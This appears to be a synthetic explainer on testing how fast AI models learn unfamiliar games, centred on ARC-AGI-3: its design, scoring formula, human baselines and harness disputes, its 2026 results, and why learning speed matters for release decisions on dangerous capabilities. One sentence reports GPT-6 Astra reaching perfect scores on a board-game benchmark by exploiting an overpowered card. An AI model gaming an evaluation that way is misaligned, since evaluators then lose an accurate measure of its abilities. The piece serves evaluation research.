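# Testing how fast an AI model learns something new, as a check before release

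## What a learning test measures and why it matters for release

A learning test measures how well or how fast an AI model learns a task that its training did not cover. Most other tests of AI models measure how many problems of a familiar kind the model gets right. Learning tests usually take the form of small games, because a designer can invent a game that nobody has played, and because people learn such games quickly, which provides a human baseline for comparison. Interest in these tests comes partly from research on intelligence and partly from concern about safety. Developers check a new model for dangerous skills before they release it, but a model that learns fast enough might acquire such a skill afterwards.

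One of these games is TU93, from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but isn't told the rules or the aim. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) paid people to play games of this kind while thinking aloud, and collected public records of AI agents playing the same games. In TU93, one participant had picked out a green endpoint as the goal before the fourteenth action, well before reaching it. A participant also noticed that an enemy followed the player's path, and planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it moved. An agent running Anthropic's Claude took a more numerical approach, writing down an enemy's patrol route as five row coordinates and working out the period of the round trip. The agent played through a harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries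 out its actions and manages its memory.

A learning test scores play like this, for example by counting the moves or attempts the player needed before it could act on what it found out.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

The idea behind such a number goes back to François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the maker of ARC-AGI-3. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet separated skill, which is what a system can do now, from the efficiency with which it acquires new skill, and defined intelligence as that efficiency. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, how much the new tasks differ from what the system has seen, the knowledge it starts with (its priors) and the experience it gets. Priors and experience count because a system with enough of either can become skilled without learning efficiently. Ying, Collins and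 colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, give the example of programs for Go, StarCraft and Atari games, which developers tune over millions or billions of steps of play. Such programs can beat any human at the game they were trained on, but this is poor evidence of how well they would play a different one. People generally need only minutes to learn the simple video games that cognitive scientists build for experiments.

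One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. The dispute hardly matters for release decisions, because predicting what a model may be able to do some months from now requires knowing how fast it learns, whether or not we call that intelligence.

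Prior knowledge causes more trouble in practice, because every player brings some to the game, so a quick solution reflects both learning and what the player already knew. In another of the games, a participant thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tested the idea, and dropped it. One AI agent related a game to peg solitaire, and another saw a different game as a version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also flips its neighbours. Liu and colleagues found analogies of this kind in 37 of 144 human records and 26 of 119 successful agent records. They also counted how often a player correctly understood a mechanic (one rule of a game) before it had operated even once. The share was 4.0% for people and between 7.3% and 11.3% for the agents. The human figure is probably too low because it relies on what people happened to say aloud, and some of the agents'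 foresight may come from training because the games are public.

### Three grades of novelty

How much a model has to learn depends on how new the task is. The least novel task is a new instance of a known one, such as a Sudoku puzzle the model has never seen. A model that already knows Sudoku can apply that knowledge without learning anything new.

Tasks can fall to this grade without their designers intending it. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes how this may have happened to its two earlier benchmarks, sets of coloured grid puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples. The Foundation kept the official test puzzles private, but a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by program and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the private set is new. The Foundation's evidence is a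 reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt contained neither the mapping nor the benchmark's name. The record is good evidence that the model had met the format before, but it cannot show how many points that familiarity added to the model's score.

The next grade is a known game with changed parameters. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, built 121 variants of tic-tac-toe. They varied the size and shape of the board, the number of pieces a player may place in a turn, and whether completing a line wins or loses, but the basic move was always to place a piece in an empty cell. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at a blank board and estimated the likely outcome without playing. The researchers could compute the outcome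 under perfect play for 78 of the games, and for those the estimates matched it fairly well (an R² of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect fit). So at this grade a player can do quite well by thinking about the rules, and a good first score need not involve any learning from experience.

At the highest grade, the player has to discover the rules or the goal. Ying and colleagues use the term "structured novelty" for cases where rules, mechanics, properties of objects or objectives are hidden at the start or change during play. A novel environment is a game or simulated setting whose rules or goals the test-taker does not know at the start, and TU93 is one. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues built 43 others for the AutumnBench benchmark, described in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025). The player first explores a small grid world for as long as it likes, with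 no goal and no reward. In one such world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink, which the player has to notice. In the test that follows, the player fills in hidden parts of a scene, spots when the world stops obeying its old rules, or plans a route to a given arrangement. The 517 human participants did substantially better than five frontier models of 2025, a gap the researchers attributed to how the models explored and revised their beliefs.

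There are no sharp boundaries between the grades. Reversing the winning condition of tic-tac-toe changes the game's objective, but a player who has read the new rule has nothing to discover. If the experimenter kept the rule secret, the same board would become a novel environment. Novelty also wears off, as Ying and colleagues stress, because both people and models become more familiar with a game each time they play it.

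### Learning in context and learning in weights

A language model can store what it has learned in its weights and in its context. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. The context is the text it can read during a session, including the record of earlier moves in a game and any notes it has made. A model with fixed weights can still play better in its tenth game than in its first if its context includes something useful from the earlier games.

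Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, set out both routes for a system that predicts the next screen of a game. On the context route, the weights θ stay as they are and the prediction draws on recent moves. On the weight route, the system corrects itself after every move:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here L is the error in predicting the next screen, ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, and η is the size of the correction. The researchers' own system, WARC, trains on recordings of other games and then plays an unfamiliar one. It sees only the last three screens and actions, so anything older can affect its predictions only through the weights. After each move, it adjusts the weights in 20 small steps, using a mixture of recent and older moves so that new learning does not erase what it learned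 earlier.

The researchers scored each prediction only on the cells that a mechanic changed, because copying the previous screen gets 98.8% of all cells right. WARC averaged 69.1% on the changed cells with weight updates and 18.4% with its weights frozen. A variant that kept a running memory instead of updating its weights reached 24.0%. Updating the weights clearly worked better here, but the network had only 35 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Large language models make much better use of context, so the result should not be generalized to them.

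The weights of a released language model normally stay fixed while people use it, so learning tests for such models mostly measure learning from information in the context. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses a board game, describes improvement through repeated attempts and note-taking as a proxy for the ability to learn on the job. This learning is lost when the session ends unless someone saves the notes and feeds them into the next one. Changes to the weights last and affect everyone who uses that copy of the model. The developer decides whether to change the weights of a model that runs on its own servers, but once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can change them.

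### Two models with the same first score

Suppose two models play the same unfamiliar game ten times, for a score out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Play | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 21 | 27 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 22 | 52 |
| 8 | 22 | 63 |
| 10 | 23 | 70 |

An evaluator who lets each model play once records a score of 20 for both and concludes that they are equally good. The models differ in their learning gain, which is the score after practice minus the score without practice. Model A gains 23 − 20 = 3 points, and model B gains 70 − 20 = 50. Measuring the first play more carefully would not reveal this difference, because the models are equally good at that point.

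Onoda and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared WARC with a version that had no earlier training on other games. Before either had seen a given mechanic operate, they predicted its effects about equally badly, with 3.7% accuracy for WARC and 3.9% for the untrained version. Averaged over everything that followed, WARC reached 69.1% and the untrained version 35.0%. Training on other games had no visible effect on WARC's first predictions, but it greatly sped up its learning. Both first scores are near the bottom of the scale, where differences are hard to see. However, DreamerV3, an established system that also learns to predict its surroundings, had the best first score of the six methods, at 14.2%, but finished fourth, with 25.9% overall.

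A better first score can also be mistaken for better learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that newer models outscored those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Epoch AI saw very little sign of learning in any of the models over as many as 30 rounds of play. In an update on 7 October, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Evaluators should check the learning curve and how the model played before crediting such a high score to learning. A single curve also doesn't characterise a model. Doubao (2026), a research page from ByteDance's AI brand, presents curves from twelve-hour runs on the EdgeBench benchmark, and their shapes differ by model and by task.

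### Dangerous-capability tests and capability thresholds

Before a release, developers mostly run dangerous-capability tests rather than learning tests. Each measures one specific harmful skill, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice to produce a pathogen. The testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, using good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. This is called elicitation, and it matters because a poor result may reflect a poor set-up. Epoch AI gives the same caution about its own negative finding on the board game, noting that there may be a fairly simple way to get better play that its staff did not find. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which stated safeguards or limits apply. A model below the threshold can be released under the ordinary safeguards, while one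 that reaches it may need tighter security, restricted access or a delay. Some limits can also cover internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model before any outside release.

A dangerous-capability test measures a model's skill on one date, after whatever practice the testers had time to give it. After release, the model will be exposed to far more people, documents and hours of trial and error. If it learns little from them, its skill should stay near the level the testers measured, but if it learns quickly, its skill may rise well above that level. With a threshold of 50 on the invented scale above, both models score below the threshold on their first play, but model B exceeds it by the sixth. Epoch AI argues that a system that could learn unfamiliar tasks as it went would be harder to clear of dangerous capabilities before release, since it could gain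 them through learning. On this reasoning, a sudden jump in learning-test scores would be grounds for trusting low dangerous-capability results less, and so possibly for holding a model back even if it had stayed under every threshold. This argument assumes that learning a game resembles learning a harmful skill. Epoch AI considers games a reasonable proxy for more consequential kinds of learning, because figuring something out from scratch is much the same activity in each.

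## How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a collection of 135 small games that its own studio made by hand. Like TU93, each game is a novel environment. The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs compared with people who were also new to the game.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes on the screen until the player acts, so a model can think for as long as it needs between moves. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation tells the model to win the game and reply with its next action, but gives no hint of what winning involves.

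Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial without words, and later levels introduce new mechanics or combine earlier ones. The designers avoided games that only make one mechanic bigger or harder. A player who forgets what it learned on level 2 will probably have to work it out again on level 4. According to *Schema* (2026), which describes an AI agent for the benchmark, the 25 public games have 183 levels in total. Liu and colleagues catalogued 320 mechanics that a player needs to finish these games, or about 13 per game.

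Another 55 games form the semi-private set. The Foundation keeps them from the public, but it has to send them to the developer's servers when it tests a commercial model, so there is a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are fully private, and the Foundation uses them for its prize competition. It made the public games easier and gave them few mechanics in common with the private ones, so that practicing on the public set would help only a little. Its official leaderboard doesn't accept results from the public set. To show why, the Foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

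### Keeping out what a model already knows

The designers could use only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide and that some objects pursue goals, simple geometry such as symmetry or being inside something, and intuitive physics such as gravity. They ruled out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game's name is a four-character code, because a descriptive name might reveal the goal.

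The restriction matters because language models were trained on text about almost everything that has a name. If a game showed a picture of a padlock, a model could guess that it needed a key without learning anything from the game. The Foundation also wanted the games to differ from existing video games and from each other. Its staff checked whether one program could solve two of the games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

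These rules reduce the advantage of prior knowledge by limiting what is in the games, but players can still draw analogies to other games they know. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that future benchmarks include mechanics that contradict familiar expectations.

### One game, from the first move

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the public game ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a target that it must match. The symbol doesn't match at the start, so the player has to change it on the way. Researchers usually call the symbol a key, although it is an abstract shape.

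A new player knows none of this. It has four arrow keys, and pressing one moves an object, which shows the player what it controls. A bar also gets shorter with each move, which suggests that moves are limited. Eventually the player steps on a particular tile and a symbol changes elsewhere on the screen. Banwait (2026) points out in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that an agent can miss this connection and conclude that the tile does nothing. A player who notices it can compare the symbol with the one at the exit and guess that the two have to match. It keeps returning to the tile until they match, then walks to the exit to end the level.

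*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) notes that the games give no feedback on progress except the end of a level, and that the level restarts if the bar runs out before the player finishes. Banwait puts the human baseline for this opening level at about ten moves.

The second level adds objects that refill the bar, and the third adds colour to the key. The player may also have to match the key's rotation, according to *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, a developer's write-up of the early games. Onoda and colleagues, who tested WARC on the public games, also mention the rotating key. On the last level of the early version, the player could see only part of the map. A player who understood the tile on level 1 can concentrate on what each new level adds. In the Foundation's study, six of the thirteen people who played ls20 finished all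 seven levels of the current version.

A player can also beat the first level by luck. The Foundation calculated that random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning it, far above the limit of 1 in 10,000 that it set for levels in general. The Foundation allows this in tutorial levels, which count for little in the score.

### Preview games that random search could solve

The Foundation became concerned about lucky wins after a preview in July 2025. For the preview, it published three games: ls20, ft09 (matching patterns) and vc33 (shifting volume between objects to bring them to given heights). It then ran a 30-day competition for AI agents and tested the entries on three other games it had kept private.

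The winner, StochasticGoose, was a neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried those more often. In vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned what was clickable. Its competition entry completed 18 levels using 255,964 actions. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had reached and completed 13 levels using 109,108 actions. ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were "too friendly to random search".

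Rudakov and his co-authors entered a program with no language model and no training. It divides the picture into blocks of a single colour, records every screen it sees and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. In eight-hour runs after the competition, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. In the game ls20, it got stuck from the third level because there were too many possible states to search. The researchers also compared several methods with a limit of 4,000 moves per game. On the private games, random play solved six levels, one more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

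If only completed levels counted, these search programs would have ranked well above the language model, even though they understood very little about the games. But the competition's scoring also counted actions. Rudakov and colleagues' search program completed 12 levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Fluxonian, which combined a language model with a small programming language, completed only five levels but used 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bug sent the submitted search program into loops that wasted actions, but the ranking reversed mainly because the search program needed so many more actions for each level it solved.

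For the full benchmark, the Foundation ran automatic players on every game for up to a million random moves, and required that they never beat a level beyond the tutorial. This protects against luck, but a systematic search can still succeed given enough moves, so the scoring formula has to account for that.

### The people behind the baseline

More than 1,200 people played the preview games online, but the Foundation couldn't be sure they were playing for the first time. It therefore ran a controlled study at a testing centre in San Francisco. Its paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026), which accompanied the release of the public-game data, reports 458 participants.

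The participants were members of the general public with a range of jobs and levels of education. The Foundation did not select them for any skill. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. On average, they got through about nine games. Each person had one attempt at a game but could restart the current level. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The Foundation excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus.

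Participants received the bonus for finishing a game, regardless of how many moves they took. They probably made some moves they would have avoided if the bonus had depended on the number of moves, which would make the human baseline easier for an AI model to beat.

About ten people tried each game. The Foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level, and otherwise sent it back to its developer. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's published data on the public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The success rate is probably lower on the private games, which the Foundation describes as significantly harder for both people and AI.

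### From moves to a score

Each level has its own human baseline. The Foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how many moves they used and takes the upper median, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains as the third-best player's count out of four or five. People who never completed the level are left out, so the baseline on the hardest levels comes from a few relatively strong players.

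If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI used, the score for a level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason or use software tools between moves without lowering its score. If the human baseline is 10 moves, an AI that also takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 gets (10/100)² = 1%.

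The formula printed in the Foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%, which implies that the cap comes after squaring. *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scoring program, also applies the cap after squaring. An AI reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, and the game score is the weighted average. There is also a cap on the game score, equal to the weighted share of the levels that the AI completed. For a game with n levels, of which the AI completes the first k:

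game score = min((1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n))

Here is an invented example with six levels, the smallest number a game can have.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 115% (capped) | 4.60 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 1.25 |
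| 6 | 60 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 9.41 and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 9.41/21, or about 45%. The AI completed five of the six levels, so its game score could have been at most 15/21, or about 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

In official tests, the Foundation stops a model when it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, because a full evaluation of a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Foundation's example of a model that takes 100 moves against a baseline of 10 therefore cannot occur in an official run. The Foundation would stop the model after 50 moves, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

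This limit could hide a model that starts slowly and then learns well, which is one of the patterns a learning test ought to detect. The levels come in sequence, so a model that needed 60 moves instead of 50 to make sense of the tutorial would never reach the remaining levels, which carry 20/21 of the weight in a six-level game. The Foundation regards the limit's effect on scores as negligible. That's true for the level where the model is stopped, since a slower model would have earned less than 4% there anyway, but the model also loses the chance to score on every later level.

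### The April 2026 change of baseline

When the benchmark came out, the Foundation used the second-best human player as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the Foundation excluded the best player to avoid outliers while keeping a realistic standard of competent play. In April 2026, the Foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%.

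One reason for the change was luck. In at least one level, players could not tell which early choice led to the shortest route, and those who guessed wrong could not finish in the minimum number of moves, however well they played afterwards. A baseline close to the best human run penalized them for this bad luck. How much the new baseline helps depends on how many people completed the level. With ten finishers, the baseline moves from the second-best player to the sixth-best. With two or three, the upper median is already the second-best player, so the baseline stays the same.

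The higher cap addressed a different complaint. Under the old rules, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after beating it by a wide margin on every other level. For example, if a player earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game and 80% on the last, the old cap gives (15 × 1.00 + 6 × 0.80)/21, or 94%. The new cap gives an average of 105%, which counts as 100%.

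ARC Prize said the scoring change affected overall scores by about half a percentage point, for people and AI alike. That is small on a 100-point scale but large for frontier models, which were scoring below 1% at the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% in The Decoder's report to 0.50% in the Foundation's April paper, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more generous baseline and a higher cap cannot lower a score, so something besides the formula must have changed between the two sets of results. ARC Prize also released new versions of 15 public games with the update, so public-game scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

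### What the squared penalty hides

The Foundation borrowed efficiency scoring from robot navigation, where a common measure multiplies success by how direct the robot's route was. It squares the ratio because it considers a plain ratio too generous to inefficient play. With a plain ratio, an AI that used twice as many moves as people would get 50%, and one that used five times as many would get 20%. Squaring reduces these scores to 25% and 4%, which leaves little reward for brute force. The Foundation also argues that counting moves is a reasonable way to approximate the time or energy that real-world actions take and the damage they may do.

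This scoring method makes sense for testing whether a model learns as efficiently as a person. It is less helpful for judging what a model might learn after release, because it doesn't separate slow success from failure. A model that finishes every level of every game in twice the human number of moves scores 25%. So does a model that matches the human baseline in a quarter of the games and can't complete a single level in the rest. The first model can evidently learn all the games, only more slowly than a person. Since a released model gets plenty of practice, someone worried about future skills should be more concerned about the first model. The number of levels completed would distinguish the two.

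The count of moves also doesn't separate exploring from carrying out a plan. A player who spends eight moves finding out how a level works and then takes the shortest route can have the same count as one who understands the level immediately but wanders on the way to the exit. For human players, the Foundation estimates how many moves exploration takes by comparing the best first attempts with the fewest moves needed by someone who already knows the game. An AI model's score includes no such comparison, so it measures learning and planning together.

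Perception also affects the score. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 as a grid of numbers, and it used 200 to 300 moves without finishing. With a picture of the same level, it needed between 12 and 24. He ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but a gap that large suggests that a poor score can reflect trouble reading the screen instead of slow learning. Scores can also make learning look faster than it is, because thinking time isn't counted. Banwait observes that counting only moves favours long calculation over trial and error. A model might match a person's number of moves after far more reasoning than any person would do. The Foundation's leaderboard shows the cost of each run next to its score, which gives a rough idea of how much computing the run used.

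Squaring also changes how progress looks over time. If three successive models need four times, twice and then exactly the human number of moves on every level, they score 6%, 25% and 100%. Most of the gain in score comes at the last step, although both steps halve the number of moves. The action limit exaggerates this, because a model that improves from twenty times the human number of moves to six times still scores zero. Anyone using the benchmark to look for a sudden rise in learning ability should therefore check the numbers of moves and completed levels before concluding much from a jump in the score.

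## ARC-AGI-3 results from March to September 2026

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. At the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own models.

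The scores below are for the semi-private games. The launch figures come from Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Most of the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that includes dates but not the harness used.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | Standard |
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% (0.50% in April) | Standard |
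| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| about 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.00% | Not stated |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
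| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, the same as Astra's result with the Provider Adapter harness. The later scores above 96% probably come from that harness too, so comparing them with Astra's 62.7% would be a mistake.

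Scores barely moved until June and then rose very quickly. The squared scoring formula can exaggerate such a rise, but the number of finished games also rose. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts the new total at six of 25. The Foundation had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning effort setting, so its score of 30.16% may not have been its best.

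The table is missing an important model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it retain their data. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the Foundation declined to run its official tests on those terms, to avoid exposing its private games. The Decoder, citing ARC Prize, gives a score of around 20% for models of that class.

The rise was also uneven. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November. Both solved roughly 80% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the older benchmark without interaction, so skill at those puzzles evidently isn't enough to do well in ARC-AGI-3's games.

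### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from the public games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player rotates a container and pours paint from it to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the key that poured the paint by its sixth. It never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then pour, and it scored zero.

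Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching a key to a target, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. People draw analogies too, but the participant who thought of a Mario teleport pipe soon dropped the idea, while the models kept making moves based on theirs.

The third failure is the most relevant to a learning test, because the model appeared to succeed at first. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this error. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus concluded that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered. An evaluator who counted only the first level would have wrongly concluded that Opus understood the game.

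The two models went wrong in somewhat different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it too confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because its official runs returned no reasoning. The Foundation had to rerun it in a mode that prompted it for fuller explanations, and its reasoning there may differ from that in the scored runs.

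### What Opus 5 and Astra did differently

Opus 5 was the first model the Foundation saw translate the games into algebra. According to The Decoder, it wrote its own equations for reflections, the kind of rule that GPT-5.5 had named but failed to use in the game ar25. Opus 5 performed at or above human level on four of the five games it newly solved.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra reduced each game to a compact shorthand of its own. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, Astra's notes recorded the level, the current rotation and each length, and linked each operation to the coordinates of the control that performed it. Astra could then write a plan as an ordered list of changes, such as extending one mechanism to length 3 before retracting another to 2. In wa30, the notes tracked the turn number, the player's position, what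 it was carrying and which way it faced. Other models had kept notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

Notes of this kind address the failures seen in May. A rule written in symbols applies to the whole game, so the player can use it directly to plan the next level. It also makes a definite prediction, and if the prediction is wrong, the player knows the rule needs correcting.

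Astra did something similar in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that let it run code, where it wrote software for each game. For TU93, the maze with moving enemies, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so the Foundation treats these runs as a joint result of the model and its software.

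With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If the median successful person took 40 moves on a level, 51.7% fewer would be about 19 moves. The human baseline is somewhat lenient, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The Foundation found that frontier models tend either to fail or to play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics. It had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more moves than people to explore them. If the finding is right, a score could rise suddenly as a model begins to understand most of the games, with few intermediate scores to warn an evaluator.

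### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was far too low for a model that had finished Pokémon FireRed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published on 29 July, attributed the low score to how the official harness handled memory.

After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the text it produces before it answers. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that led to them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves either.

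Suppose a model playing ls20 concludes that stepping on a certain tile changes the key. Unless it writes this down, it loses the conclusion on the next turn and has to infer it again from the record of moves. Later, the moves that showed the effect drop out of the record too. The first of OpenAI's two settings, retained reasoning, keeps the original conclusion in the context. The second, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, so the model can keep what it learned about the tile after the details are gone.

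With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

Both of these scores are for the 25 public games, and the 7.8% is for the semi-private ones. The public games are easier. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.4% on the semi-private ones. On the public games, the two settings roughly tripled the score, while comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would make the gain look fivefold. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score had risen in the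 same proportion as its public score, it would have been about 22%.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its complaint was reasonable. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The official harness therefore put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage that users would not normally encounter.

François Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he said developers could use general settings open to every user of their service, but still couldn't use harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged a "potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought it tolerable as long as the settings and costs are reported clearly. The Foundation has published results for both harnesses since Astra.

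Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a continuing objection that Astra's 99.9% depends on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason to rank models by their Standard scores. But a release decision is about what users can do with one model, and those users get the developer's memory features, so the Provider Adapter score is the better guide. Testers of dangerous capabilities put effort into elicitation for the same reason.

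### Astra's scores by reasoning effort

The Foundation ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting. The costs are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference (points) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
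| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes two effort settings, max and high. The difference is 35.9 points when both are at max effort and 80.5 points at low effort.

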